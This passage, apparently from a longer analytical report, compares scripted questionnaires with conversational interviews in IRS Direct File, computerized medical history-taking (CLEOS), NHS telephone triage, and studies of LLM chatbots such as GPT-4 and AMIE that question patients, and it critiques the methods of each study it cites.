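Even a plainly worded question can require a legal judgement. A user may have to decide whether her father was "physically or mentally unable to care for" himself, or whether she paid more than half the cost of a home she shared with her sister. Direct File put short explanations next to many such questions. When it asked whether spouses had lived together, it added that time apart for school, work, illness or military service still counted as living together. The same approach worked in the survey experiments, where interviewers did better when they explained a term without waiting to be asked.

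The explanation helps a couple separated by a six-month posting. It helps less if one of them took a job in another city while the marriage was failing, because they have to decide whether the absence was temporary. Users could ask IRS staff by live chat, but the staff answered only basic tax law questions. Treasury lawyers had concluded that the program could recommend a filing status without giving tax advice if it applied general logic to clear facts. When the facts were unclear, the taxpayer had to decide.

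### Errors that nobody notices

Direct File asked everyone whether they had made estimated tax payments, which are advance payments that mostly apply to people with income from outside a regular job. *Direct File and data import / pre-population* (Zucker and Given, 2026) reports that some users who had never made one entered their property tax or the tax their employer had withheld. They had no reason to suspect that they had misunderstood the question.

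The IRS can correct that mistake because it has its own record of these payments. Its computers also reject returns with certain errors, such as a missing form or an amount above a limit. But no record shows how many months a nephew lived with his aunt, so if she miscounts, the return may still look correct.

*Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, identified 41 rejection rules that Direct File could have checked before a return was sent. It did not check them, and 2,037 people submitted returns that broke those rules and had to fix them. By 20 April 2025, the IRS had corrected the programming for seven of the rules.

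People who build government software told Thomas and colleagues in interviews that a missing question is harder to spot than a wrong one. The Direct File team kept a few hundred invented tax situations and recorded the order of screens for each, so that they would notice if a code change altered the interview. This protects the questions already in the script, but it cannot reveal one that nobody thought to write. By the second year, probably nobody understood every part of the program.

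### Questions that data can answer

Tax software can spare users a question when the agency already has the answer in its files. In 2024, Direct File needed up to three screens to collect an identity protection PIN, a six-digit number that guards against fraudulent returns. It asked whether the user had one, whether she was ready to enter it, and what it was. In 2025, the program looked up the PIN itself. It showed users who had one a single screen with the number filled in and skipped the step for everyone else.

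Another change removed a question that many taxpayers get wrong. To prove their identity, taxpayers normally have to enter last year's income or a PIN from last year's return. Direct File users had already proved their identity when they logged in, so in 2025 the program stopped asking most of them for this information. The IRS rejected 12% of Direct File submissions that season, down from 27% in the pilot, and TIGTA partly credits this change for the drop. Comparing two years is not a controlled test, but the drop is consistent with users having one fewer answer to mistype.

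Importing wages saved users less work than they might have hoped. TIGTA checked 31,742 imported wage statements and found that the federal wages and tax withheld matched IRS records, but the IRS's copies lacked some details of retirement contributions and state taxes, so most people still had to find their own copy and type in the rest. Statements of bank interest reached the IRS on 13 April on average, two days before the usual filing deadline. The program also could not import anything about a spouse, because the spouse had not logged in and given consent.

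Government files lack some of the facts a return needs. Zucker and Given give the example of someone who takes in her sister's son and becomes his main carer. She may now qualify for Head of Household status and thousands of dollars in credits, but the IRS doesn't know that the boy has moved. Because of such cases, they argue, the IRS would have to ask everyone what has changed in order to identify the roughly 40% of taxpayers whose returns it could calculate correctly. This is a problem for the popular proposal to send those taxpayers finished returns.

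People can confirm an answer faster than they can write one, but they may confirm it without reading it. In the IRS's usability sessions, some people checked imported data line by line, while others skimmed it because they assumed the IRS must be right. The data was sometimes wrong because Direct File did not import corrected wage statements. The next step, which was not built, would have filled in family details from last year's return and could have saved at least 10 to 12 screens per household member. It would also have made careless confirmation riskier, since family details change more often than Social Security numbers.

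### Two filing seasons

People who finished their returns with Direct File liked it. Government Executive (2025) reports that 94% of surveyed users in the second season rated it "excellent" or "above average", and that the IRS accepted 91% of returns on the first try. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says pilot users reported that it was easier than their previous method.

The survey left out everyone who started and gave up, who were the majority. In 2024, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, more than 3.3 million people opened the eligibility checker, 423,450 logged in, and 140,803 had a return accepted. In 2025, 751,000 people registered, and 59% of them did not submit a return through the program. Many may have found that they were ineligible, which would be a problem with the program's scope rather than its questions. Others may have hit a technical fault, lost patience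 or only wanted to look. The IRS did not survey those who left because few of them had agreed to be contacted, so the high ratings are little evidence of how burdensome they found the interview.

Direct File ended for reasons that had little to do with how it asked questions. Its team received an order to stop development in mid-March 2025, and the Treasury announced the suspension that October, citing low participation and relatively high costs and burdens compared with other free options. Zucker and Given (2026), in *Direct File usage and cost levels*, put participation at 1% of eligible taxpayers in both 2024 and 2025, and blame the new administration for undermining publicity in 2025. Weaker publicity that year does not explain the same figure in 2024, although the 2024 season was a limited pilot. The Economic Security Project's *The story of Direct File and tax access reform*, an insiders'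 account, describes the closure as inevitable after the 2024 election. Danny Werfel, who had run the IRS when the project began, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the dispute was about whether the government should offer such a service, not whether this one worked.

### Where a chatbot fits

Direct File's design principles included help from "humans, not bots", but in 2025 the IRS added a chatbot that answered only questions about who could use the service. People used it more than 16,000 times, and TIGTA reports that it resolved 68% of these exchanges without a live chat. That figure doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. If the chatbot wrongly told a retiree that the program supported her pension, she might leave satisfied and learn an hour later that she couldn't use the program. Measuring the chatbot's accuracy would have required comparing its answers with the program's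 list of supported situations.

Helping with the return itself is harder, because the assistant has to notice what the user leaves out. The IRS's designers observed that people may not connect ordinary events, such as a move or a child's thirteenth or seventeenth birthday, with their taxes. Someone describing her year in her own words is therefore likely to omit them, while a scripted interview always includes a question about the child's date of birth. But she might well mention that her nephew moved in last spring, and a language model could recognize that this affects her filing status.

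Tax software could combine the two methods. The model would turn her account into proposed facts, such as the nephew's relationship to her and the month he arrived, and she would confirm them. A fact graph would then calculate what follows from those facts and which others are still missing, and the model could ask for the missing ones and explain the terms. The main new risk would be that she confirms a wrong entry without reading it, as some users did with imported data. A test of such an assistant should therefore start with invented taxpayers whose correct returns are known, and check the finished return as well as the answers in the chat.

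## Scripted medical histories and telephone triage

Doctors taking a medical history ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and diseases in the family. Software can ask these questions too, much as Direct File asked about children and household costs. But the designers of medical software have to use medical knowledge to work out which facts matter to a diagnosis, because no statute lists them.

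CLEOS is a history-taking program owned by the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Sweden. It has more than 17,000 decision nodes, the points where a patient's answer determines what comes next. Patients use a tablet and mostly answer by choosing yes or no, picking from a list or tapping on a drawing. They can type in a few places, for instance when none of the listed words describes their pain (Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026, *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*).

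### Branches and gates

Karin, an invented patient, comes to an emergency department with chest pain. CLEOS shows her a drawing of a body with the chest area in blue and asks whether pain there is the reason she came. She taps yes, then marks the painful spots on another drawing. CLEOS then asks about signs of heart disease, such as whether the pain spreads and whether exertion brings it on.

Zakim, Braun and colleagues (2008), in *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice*, describe how her answers could determine the program's next questions. If the pain seems to come from the lining of the lungs, which typically hurts when a person breathes in, the next questions are about the lungs. If the pain comes and goes and always follows swallowing, they are about swallowing disorders and then the digestive system.

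Each set of branching questions, or tree, has a gate that checks earlier answers. Karin enters the first chest-pain tree only if she has already said yes to at least one of two questions. A master tree takes every patient through all the organ systems, so a change of direction doesn't cancel the heart questions. At the end, rules built from AND, OR and NOT turn her answers into a report, which might include "symptoms compatible with angina" (pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart).

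Gates reduce the number of questions a patient has to answer, but a mistake at a gate can hide every question behind it. In the 2008 study, a young woman with a kidney infection told CLEOS that she had kidney problems. The program had suitable follow-up questions, but a programming error kept it from asking them, and its report showed no acute problem. Patients make mistakes too. Three people with diabetes answered no when CLEOS asked whether they had it, so the program would have skipped any question that depended on a yes.

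### Computer histories and doctors' notes

Researchers have compared history-taking programs with doctors for decades. Zakim and colleagues summarize a 2003 review by Bachman, in which computer-taken histories contained more information than doctors' histories in 25 of 28 comparisons. However, some of those studies only counted symptoms or questions, and a program that asks hundreds of questions will score higher on that measure even if the doctor asked all the important ones.

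The 2008 study counted medical problems instead. At a hospital in Stuttgart, 45 emergency patients used CLEOS within 48 hours of giving a doctor their history. The computer histories contained 160 problems that the doctors' histories lacked, including symptoms of low blood sugar in 13 people with diabetes and a high risk of falling in 10 patients. The doctors had recorded 13 problems that CLEOS missed. Some patients had given CLEOS wrong answers. The script also had no questions about skin lesions, and it included questions about weight loss only in connection with particular diseases.

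Two features of the study favoured CLEOS. Zakim, who designed the program, extracted its findings and tabulated the comparison. The patients had also talked to a doctor first, which may have helped them remember more.

Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues largely removed the second problem in *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* (2021). They studied 410 people with chest pain at a Stockholm emergency department, almost all of whom started CLEOS before a doctor examined them. They looked for four items: where the pain was, whether it spread to the jaw or neck, whether it began during physical activity, and whether the patient had taken nitroglycerin, a drug that relieves angina. A recorded "no" counted as much as a "yes". All four items appeared in 409 of the CLEOS files and in 3 of the doctors' records.

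That gap is in what doctors wrote down. A busy doctor may ask about the jaw, hear "no" and not record it. Zakim and colleagues cite observations of doctors at work that found gaps in the questioning, but their own comparison can't distinguish questions doctors skipped from answers they didn't record.

### Scoring a checklist with a checklist

A script built from a checklist will score well on that checklist. This objection fully applies to a randomized pilot by Roemer, Wilhelmi and colleagues (2026), *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*. It involved 43 patients in Germany at increased risk of an inflammatory rheumatic disease. Before their appointments, 22 received a link to an online questionnaire and the other 21 had usual care. A reviewer then checked the doctors' notes for a list of screening items. Median completeness was 100% with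 the questionnaire and 46.9% without it.

The software turned patients' answers into a summary that doctors could copy, and all 22 notes contained it largely word for word. As Roemer and colleagues acknowledge, the summaries and the scoring checklists used the same items. Pasting in a summary therefore almost guaranteed a score near 100%. The reviewer didn't know which patients had used the questionnaire, but that couldn't correct for the shared items. A note could score 100% even if it left out the patient's main worry, as long as that worry wasn't on the checklist. False answers also counted as complete, because the reviewer checked only whether each item was present.

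The pilot still has some value, since the items came largely from established screening tools. Without the questionnaire, notes from the orthopaedic clinic covered only 10% of the items for back-pain patients. One of the five orthopaedic patients in the questionnaire group reported every listed sign of an inflammatory spinal disease, and the clinic referred that patient to a specialist. A script can evidently get known, useful facts into the notes, but the pilot didn't test whether a script brings out more than the doctor learned in conversation.

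Zakim and colleagues mention a "checklist effect" as a possible explanation for some of the older results. Reminding doctors what to ask can improve their histories without any software, so a printed card might provide part of the gain. A fairer trial would give the doctors in the comparison group the same list and judge both groups by something not on it, such as the final diagnosis. In one earlier study, a computer history combined with decision support detected no more problems than usual care, although the patients were relatively young outpatients.

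The Stockholm researchers have since checked CLEOS answers against what happened to the patients. Brandberg and colleagues used the answers in four scores that estimate the risk of a heart attack or similar event, which they could calculate for 838 of 1,000 patients. Depending on the score, between 0.7% and 1.5% of the patients rated low risk had such an event within 30 days. Patient outcomes are a better test than a checklist, but the scores also use a heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage, so their accuracy doesn't come from the answers alone.

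### Diabetes and pain

CLEOS and doctors agree much better about a patient's diagnoses than about the patient's pain. Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2024), in *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification of patients*, compared the two item by item for the same 1,000 patients. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

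A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For pain in the centre of the chest, CLEOS and the notes agreed in 58.2% of the 960 cases where both had an answer. Chance alone would have produced 44.6% agreement, given how often each recorded a yes. Kappa is therefore (0.582 − 0.446) / (1 − 0.446), or about 0.25.

| Item | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Known coronary artery disease | 0.91 |
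| Diabetes | 0.85 |
| High blood pressure | 0.74 |
| Pain spreading to the arm | 0.70 |
| Family history of early heart disease | 0.57 |
| Sweating | 0.28 |
| Pain relieved by rest | 0.26 |
| Pain in the centre of the chest | 0.25 |
| Pain brought on by emotional stress | 0.19 |

A doctor has usually already diagnosed a patient's diabetes or coronary disease, so the patient only has to report it. A closed question works well for this, although neither a structured interview nor an open conversation will find diabetes that nobody has diagnosed. Family history also has a right answer, but a patient may not know how old her father was when his heart trouble began, so her answer to a scripted question may be unreliable.

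Patients describing pain are reporting an experience, and they have no earlier diagnosis to repeat. Karin has to fit what she feels into the program's options, and a doctor has to fit what she says into a note. In the 2021 study, 80% of the patients whose notes recorded that the pain began during exercise denied this to CLEOS. Half of those whose notes recorded no pain in the jaw or neck reported it to CLEOS. Fading memory is unlikely to explain the discrepancies, at least those about the location of pain, because they were as common among patients who were still in pain.

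Low agreement doesn't show which account is wrong. In Stuttgart, doctors recorded angina in two men who denied such pain to CLEOS, and imaging confirmed that both had coronary disease. But doctors also recorded angina in two women whose CLEOS histories didn't mention it, and catheter examinations of their hearts found no disease. Some of the Stockholm disagreements may come from vague notes, since more than half of the doctors' records in the 2021 study didn't give a precise site for the pain.

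A script can therefore ask most of the questions about established facts, with a check on the answers that would change treatment. When a question is about the patient's experience, the service should keep her own words next to the option she chose. If the two don't match, a doctor, or perhaps a chatbot built on a language model, can ask her what she meant.

### Tired patients

A full CLEOS interview is too long for most people in an emergency department. Only 209 of the 1,000 Stockholm patients finished it. The most common reasons for stopping were being sent home (234 patients) and tiredness (204). Only 15 stopped because the questions seemed irrelevant or too numerous. Patients born outside Europe stopped because of tiredness more often than others, possibly because answering in Swedish took more effort.

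Many unfinished interviews were still useful because the designers had put questions about chest pain and heart risks first. Even so, collecting enough information for one common risk score took a median of 23 minutes. In *Performance of computerized self-reported medical history taking and HEAR score* (Brandberg, Schierenbeck and colleagues, 2024), 312 patients stopped too early to supply the necessary answers.

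Far fewer people fail to complete shorter scripts in calmer settings. *Computer-assisted medical history taking prior to patient consultation* (Hauber, Schirm and colleagues, 2024) tested a tablet interview of 25 to 48 questions in a German cardiology practice. Of the 2,513 patients approached, 2,415 gave complete histories. The cardiologist, who had helped write the questions, estimated that the system saved her about an hour a day. Her patients had appointments and were not waiting in an emergency department, so the length of the script explains only part of the difference in completion.

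### Emergencies first

Telephone triage has a narrower purpose than a medical history. It determines how soon someone needs care and from whom, but not necessarily what is wrong. England's 111 line for urgent health problems and about half of the country's ambulance services use a script called NHS Pathways. They use it for over 15 million calls a year, according to *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, a page from the RCGP, the professional body for family doctors. The people who read out the questions are trained but are not clinicians.

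According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, the call handler first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and about serious conditions that callers often name correctly themselves, such as a heart attack or stroke. A sufficiently serious answer triggers an ambulance and ends the triage questions. Otherwise, the handler opens a body map, chooses the area of the main or worst symptom, and works down from more serious possibilities to less serious ones. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that the questions continue until the handler reaches a possibility that the caller's answers can't safely rule out. Callers who are asked more questions therefore usually have less serious problems.

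This order makes sense because a person who can't breathe may not survive a ten-minute interview. Also, once one answer justifies an ambulance, no later answer about a rash or a sore throat would make it unnecessary, so further triage questions would only add delay. The rent office could likewise ask Ruth about court letters and eviction dates before income.

The script depends on the caller having a main symptom. If several seem equally bad, the handler should ask a clinician for advice. The designers must also decide what an uncertain answer means. In a recent release, NHS Pathways changed the script for unexplained bruising so that "not sure" counts as "no" when callers are asked about new marks under the skin, as it does in most of the system for a suspected blood-poisoning rash. A change like this applies to every caller at once, whether it makes triage better or worse.

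### Over-triage and under-triage

Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, and under-triage means rating it as less urgent. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 98,946 calls in north-west England. A call handler using NHS Pathways had first assessed each caller, and then a clinician, typically a nurse, had reassessed them with different software. The researchers used hospital records to see what happened in the next 24 hours.

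| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Callers rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of those callers who went to an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
| Share of the most urgent emergency patients whom they had rated as able to wait more than six hours | 5% | 16% |

The last row covers 3,003 people whom emergency staff rated as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. The handlers gave far too many callers a high rating, but they underrated fewer of the sickest people. Sexton and colleagues conclude that the script is too cautious to use without the clinicians, because it would send hospitals a great deal of avoidable work.

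The comparison probably makes the clinicians look better than they were. They spoke to callers last, so their advice affected who went to hospital, and a caller reassured by a nurse might stay at home. The study also leaves out the roughly half of 111 calls that never reach this second step, including those where the handler recommends self-care. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier research in which 11% of people advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged that 88% of those who came had urgent needs.

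Under-triage was more visible during the first wave of COVID-19. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) followed 40,261 adults who called 111 in and around Yorkshire with suspected infection. The service advised 24,335 of them to care for themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, and 310 of that group (1.3%) died or needed organ support within 30 days. These 310 were about a quarter of all the callers who died or needed organ support in that period. Some may have been fairly well when they called, so the advice was not necessarily wrong at the time.

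The study also found that repeat calls were a warning sign. Among people who became seriously ill, those who had called three or more times had about four times the odds of having received falsely reassuring advice, compared with those who had called once. A script that treats every call as new can miss this sign, even though the service could get the number of calls from its own records without asking the caller. Marincowitz and colleagues passed the finding on to the service so that it could take repeat calls into account.

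### Drinking, sex and smoking

Patients may find it easier to admit embarrassing things to a computer than to a doctor. The Stuttgart histories are consistent with this. CLEOS identified five patients with signs of problem drinking, five with erectile dysfunction and four with untreated depression, and none of these problems appeared in the doctors' notes. But the doctors may not have asked about them. Only 3% of the 98 patients who tried the program said its questions were too personal. This suggests that patients tolerated the questions, but not that they answered more honestly.

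The Stockholm figures on smoking seem to point the other way. Of the 705 patients with an answer in both CLEOS and the notes, 33 were smokers only in the notes and 2 only in CLEOS. The researchers' coding is a more likely explanation than patients hiding their smoking from the tablet. That analysis counts 59 current smokers among the 790 patients who answered the question in CLEOS, while Brandberg and colleagues, writing later in 2024 about the same interviews, count 90. If the extra 31 are mostly among the 33 who were smokers only in the notes, the apparent concealment almost disappears.

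The women in the Zambian survey may have told some interviewers more than others, but that doesn't show that they would have told a computer even more. A direct test would randomly assign people to answer the same questions either from a doctor or on a screen, and it would also have to control who sees the answers. Patients in the 2021 study were told that their doctors would not see what they entered in CLEOS, and that promise could encourage frankness whether a person or a computer asked the questions.

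## Patients describing symptoms to an AI chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that found one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. Most general-purpose chatbots have no set list of medical questions to ask, so users decide which symptoms to mention.

Bean and colleagues tested how well describing symptoms to an AI chatbot works with 1,298 people in the UK in 2024. Each participant read about an invented patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and had to name the relevant conditions and choose a kind of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote ten of these scenarios and agreed on the right care for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

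Three groups discussed the scenarios with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. An answer counted as right if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. The groups chose the right care about equally often, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

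The chat transcripts show that this happened in two stages:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one during the chat | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the score fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the chat, and by at least 34 more between the chat and the user's answer. So the larger loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per chat, but only about a third were right, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Asking users more questions would not directly solve this problem, although a better-informed chatbot might make fewer wrong suggestions.

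### Symptoms that people left out

The drop between the full scenario and the chat is partly due to missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either because the chatbot asked or on their own, but the other nine never did. One user, whose scenario described gallstones, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

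A missing detail may have changed the advice in two other chats, both with GPT-4o. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. One also said the headache had started suddenly, and the chatbot correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other user to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of models responding inconsistently to similar messages. That is fair, since the three symptoms both users described were alarming enough on their own, but a doctor would also have asked how the headache began.

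Omissions explain only part of the drop. One chatbot focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, which had little to do with the illness. The questions also differed. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas a user who asks what to do about a headache may get advice that names no condition.

The experiment shows that people leave things out, but it didn't test whether a script would fix this, because none of the four groups answered a prepared list of questions about symptoms. Asking everyone with a headache whether it came on suddenly would probably have brought out that detail. It is less certain that the user would then have chosen the right care, since so many users didn't act on correct suggestions.

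The participants were also not ill. They had just read the symptoms, so they were unlikely to forget them, but they had to guess which ones mattered. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

The three models are old, and current ones are much stronger. But more medical knowledge would have done little to prevent the omissions, because these models already did well when they had all the facts. To improve on these results, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its conclusions more clearly.

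Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users, language models playing the person being interviewed. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the people had, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the human scores. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore overestimate how well a chatbot works and misjudge which illnesses cause trouble.

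### What silence means

A very long list of possible facts is a good reason to let patients choose what to mention. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for recommending antidepressants that can use 1,499 items of medical history, including 700 diagnoses and 550 medicines. In a conversation, patients only have to recall what happened to them, whereas a survey covering every item would include hundreds that don't apply to them.

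Alemi and colleagues also built a multiple-choice survey, which picked each question by how much the answer was likely to reveal. It needed fewer than 13 questions on average, but it covered only the items that mattered most for choosing a drug.

The weakness of the argument is that a patient may have a symptom she doesn't mention. Suppose Karin, the patient with chest pain, describes her morning to a chatbot and never mentions her jaw. Her jaw may be fine, or it may ache and she may not connect it with her heart. CLEOS would have asked her and recorded a yes or a no. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a review of AI tools that question patients before a consultation, recommends that a summary list a symptom as denied only if the patient denied it. A chatbot could follow this rule by letting Karin talk freely, then asking about the few unmentioned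 symptoms that would change what happens next.

### The same 15 questions asked three ways

Li and colleagues' study at a walk-in clinic near Toronto compared a fixed questionnaire, a GPT-4 chatbot and hidden health professionals. All three used the same chat window, so they differed mainly in how they handled the 15 questions. An answer counted as satisfactory only if it met all four of the study's criteria, which included clarity and relevance.

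Patients' answers to the questionnaire were satisfactory 79.7% of the time, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4 and 92.1% for the professionals. Only the difference between the questionnaire and the professionals was statistically significant, though the difference between the questionnaire and GPT-4 came close (p = .085). Even these results are probably less certain than the tests suggest, because the tests treated every answer as independent although each patient gave about 15.

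About two-thirds of GPT-4's lead over the questionnaire came from patients' first answers, before any follow-up question. One likely reason is that GPT-4 could refer to what the patient had already said. When a patient mentioned an insect bite, GPT-4 asked what symptoms the bite was causing, and the patient listed a rash, itching, redness and swelling. The questionnaire asked a patient with ear pain, "What symptoms are you experiencing?" and the patient answered that it was ear pain.

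GPT-4 followed up on 8 of 37 poor first answers and the professionals on 22 of 41, a significant difference. The gap was widest for unclear answers, where GPT-4 followed up on 1 of 20 and the professionals on 9 of 15. GPT-4 had been explicitly instructed to follow up on vague replies. Language models also tend not to ask questions in other tasks.

This affected patients with several problems most. One patient mentioned brown patches on the face, loss of balance after a car accident, body pain, depression and anxiety. GPT-4 asked for a single discomfort score covering all of them, and the patient answered "6". In contrast, a professional who heard about ingrown hairs, sensitivity to noise and headaches suggested going through them one by one.

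The questionnaire did about as well as the others on questions that have short, definite answers:

| Question | Questionnaire | GPT-4 | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Past surgery | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Discomfort from 1 to 10 | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| Reason for the visit | 69% | 69% | 88% |
| Symptoms | 62% | 83% | 80% |
| Tobacco, alcohol and drugs | 62% | 63% | 100% |
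| Current medicines | 54% | 94% | 81% |

The groups were so small that one patient moves a figure by six to eight points, so only the large differences deserve attention.

Some of the questionnaire's low scores come from bad questions. Patients could answer "Are you currently taking any medications?" with a bare yes, which counted as too shallow. The question about tobacco, alcohol and drugs combines three questions. A branching script could follow every yes with "Which ones?" and ask about tobacco, alcohol and drugs separately, much as Direct File split up its questions about children. Li and colleagues therefore tested adaptive questioning against a rather weak structured interview. A better script would probably have narrowed the gap on medicines and smoking.

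A structured interview would have helped less with an unexpected answer. When a patient said she took "the pill", the professional checked that she meant a contraceptive and then asked how long she had been taking it. An interview's designer can foresee that phrase, but not every ambiguous thing patients might say.

### Scripted chatbots and web forms

People may like a chatbot because of its chat window, the way it questions them, or both. Trials of chatbots that follow a fixed script help separate these two reasons, because the exchange looks like a conversation but the chatbot cannot depart from its script.

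*Virtual conversational agents versus online forms* (Soni, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 206 people completed a standard health assessment twice, once with a scripted chatbot and once on an online form. About 70% preferred the chatbot, even though it took longer. Scores on a standard usability scale were almost the same, at 69.7 for the chatbot and 67.7 for the form.

*Usability, Engagement, and Report Usefulness of Chatbot-Based Family Health History Data Collection* (Nguyen, 2024) also compared how much information a scripted chatbot and a form collected. The trial randomly assigned people recruited online to record their family's illnesses with one of the two, and analysed results from 205 of them. The chatbot users finished in an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.0 for the form users, and rated their tool more usable, at 80.2 compared with 61.9. But they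 reported fewer conditions, an average of 7.8 compared with 10.1.

The likely cause is a screening question in the chatbot's script. The form took everyone through 11 groups of conditions, while the chatbot first showed the names of the groups, asked which ones applied, and skipped the rest. A user who knew that her aunt had a certain disease, but not which group it belonged to, might never see its name. Nguyen had added the screening question, which made the chatbot quicker, after people in a pilot complained about irrelevant questions.

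The trial can't show how many real illnesses the chatbot missed, because participants didn't have to enter their true family history. But one chatbot user's comment suggests that seeing a full list helps people remember: "I was able to recall family problems that I initially didn't think of."

Neither trial gives evidence that a chat window by itself gets people to report more facts. The chat format can make questions more pleasant to answer, which may keep some people from giving up. High ratings for a medical chatbot are therefore weak evidence that it asks good questions.

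### Giving the chatbot a list of topics

A language model can also work from a list of topics while composing its own questions, which makes the interview a hybrid intake. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the list helps. Six people acted out 66 written cases for several versions of a chatbot built on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. Some versions had only brief instructions to interview a patient, while others had a detailed outline that began with the main symptom and then covered related symptoms, past illnesses, treatment, family history, and smoking and alcohol. The researchers also tested the chatbot with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before writing each question.

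For comparison, the actors also used Ubie, a commercial symptom checker with multiple-choice questions. Doctors scored each version's coverage of the relevant facts:

| Version | All facts | Past illnesses | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and thinking | 72.3% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Thinking only | 60.5% | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| Outline only | 59.8% | 36.0% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 54.0% | 45.6% | 21.4% |
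| Symptom checker | 51.1% | 94.7% | 3.6% |

Without the outline or the thinking mode, the model and the symptom checker differed by only three points, which was not significant. Free conversation therefore helped little until the model had some guidance about what to cover.

The outline alone was not enough either. Family history came late in the outline, and the researchers ended every chat after 15 questions without telling the model about the limit. The version with the outline but no thinking mode seems to have used most of its questions on the current illness. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software track which topics remain and how many questions are left.

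The checklist problem from the German rheumatology pilot arises here too. The outline and the doctors' checklists both followed standard medical history-taking, which favours a chatbot that has the outline. Under social history, though, the outline mentioned only smoking and alcohol, while the checklists also included work and other habits. Even the best version covered only 45% of that category. The chatbot mostly left out what its outline left out, as a script would have.

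The comparison with the symptom checker is the least reliable part of the study, because the checker had its own purpose and stopping rules and the doctors could tell its transcripts from the others. Also, unlike real patients, the actors knew the relevant facts from reading the case.

### AMIE at a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, also mixes fixed stages with improvised questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. The patients typed their answers up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, which is much newer than the GPT-4 used in Li and colleagues' study.

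AMIE first asks about the main complaint and then takes a history. Throughout the chat, it updates a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, which it uses to choose the next question. Before giving any diagnosis, it summarizes what it has understood and invites corrections. It then presents the possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor and answers any remaining questions.

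AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis or something very close for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor. Its first choice was right for 55 of the 98 (56%). Other doctors, who didn't know which list came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's own doctors. But they considered the clinic doctors' plans for tests and treatment more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

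These results show that a chatbot can collect enough information from real patients to suggest sensible diagnoses. Every patient used AMIE, so we can't tell whether its questions drew out more information than a form or an ordinary appointment would have. The final diagnoses were also not fully independent of AMIE, because the clinic's doctors received its transcript and list of suggested diagnoses before the appointment and might have been more likely to settle on one of them. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis.

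The patients were also easier to interview than many others would be. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and each patient had booked for a single complaint, spoke English and had a device other than a phone. The study excluded mental health complaints and pregnancy. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one, though supervisors interjected three times, once to check for a possible emergency. The absence of stops in 100 chats is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of stops of up to about 3%.

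Two of the 114 people who started a chat had to leave the study after it emerged in conversation that they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for their visit in the clinic's records. The recorded reasons met the study's rules, but one patient had a concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The true share of such mismatches could be higher, because the researchers report only the ones that led to exclusion.

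### PreA at two Chinese hospitals

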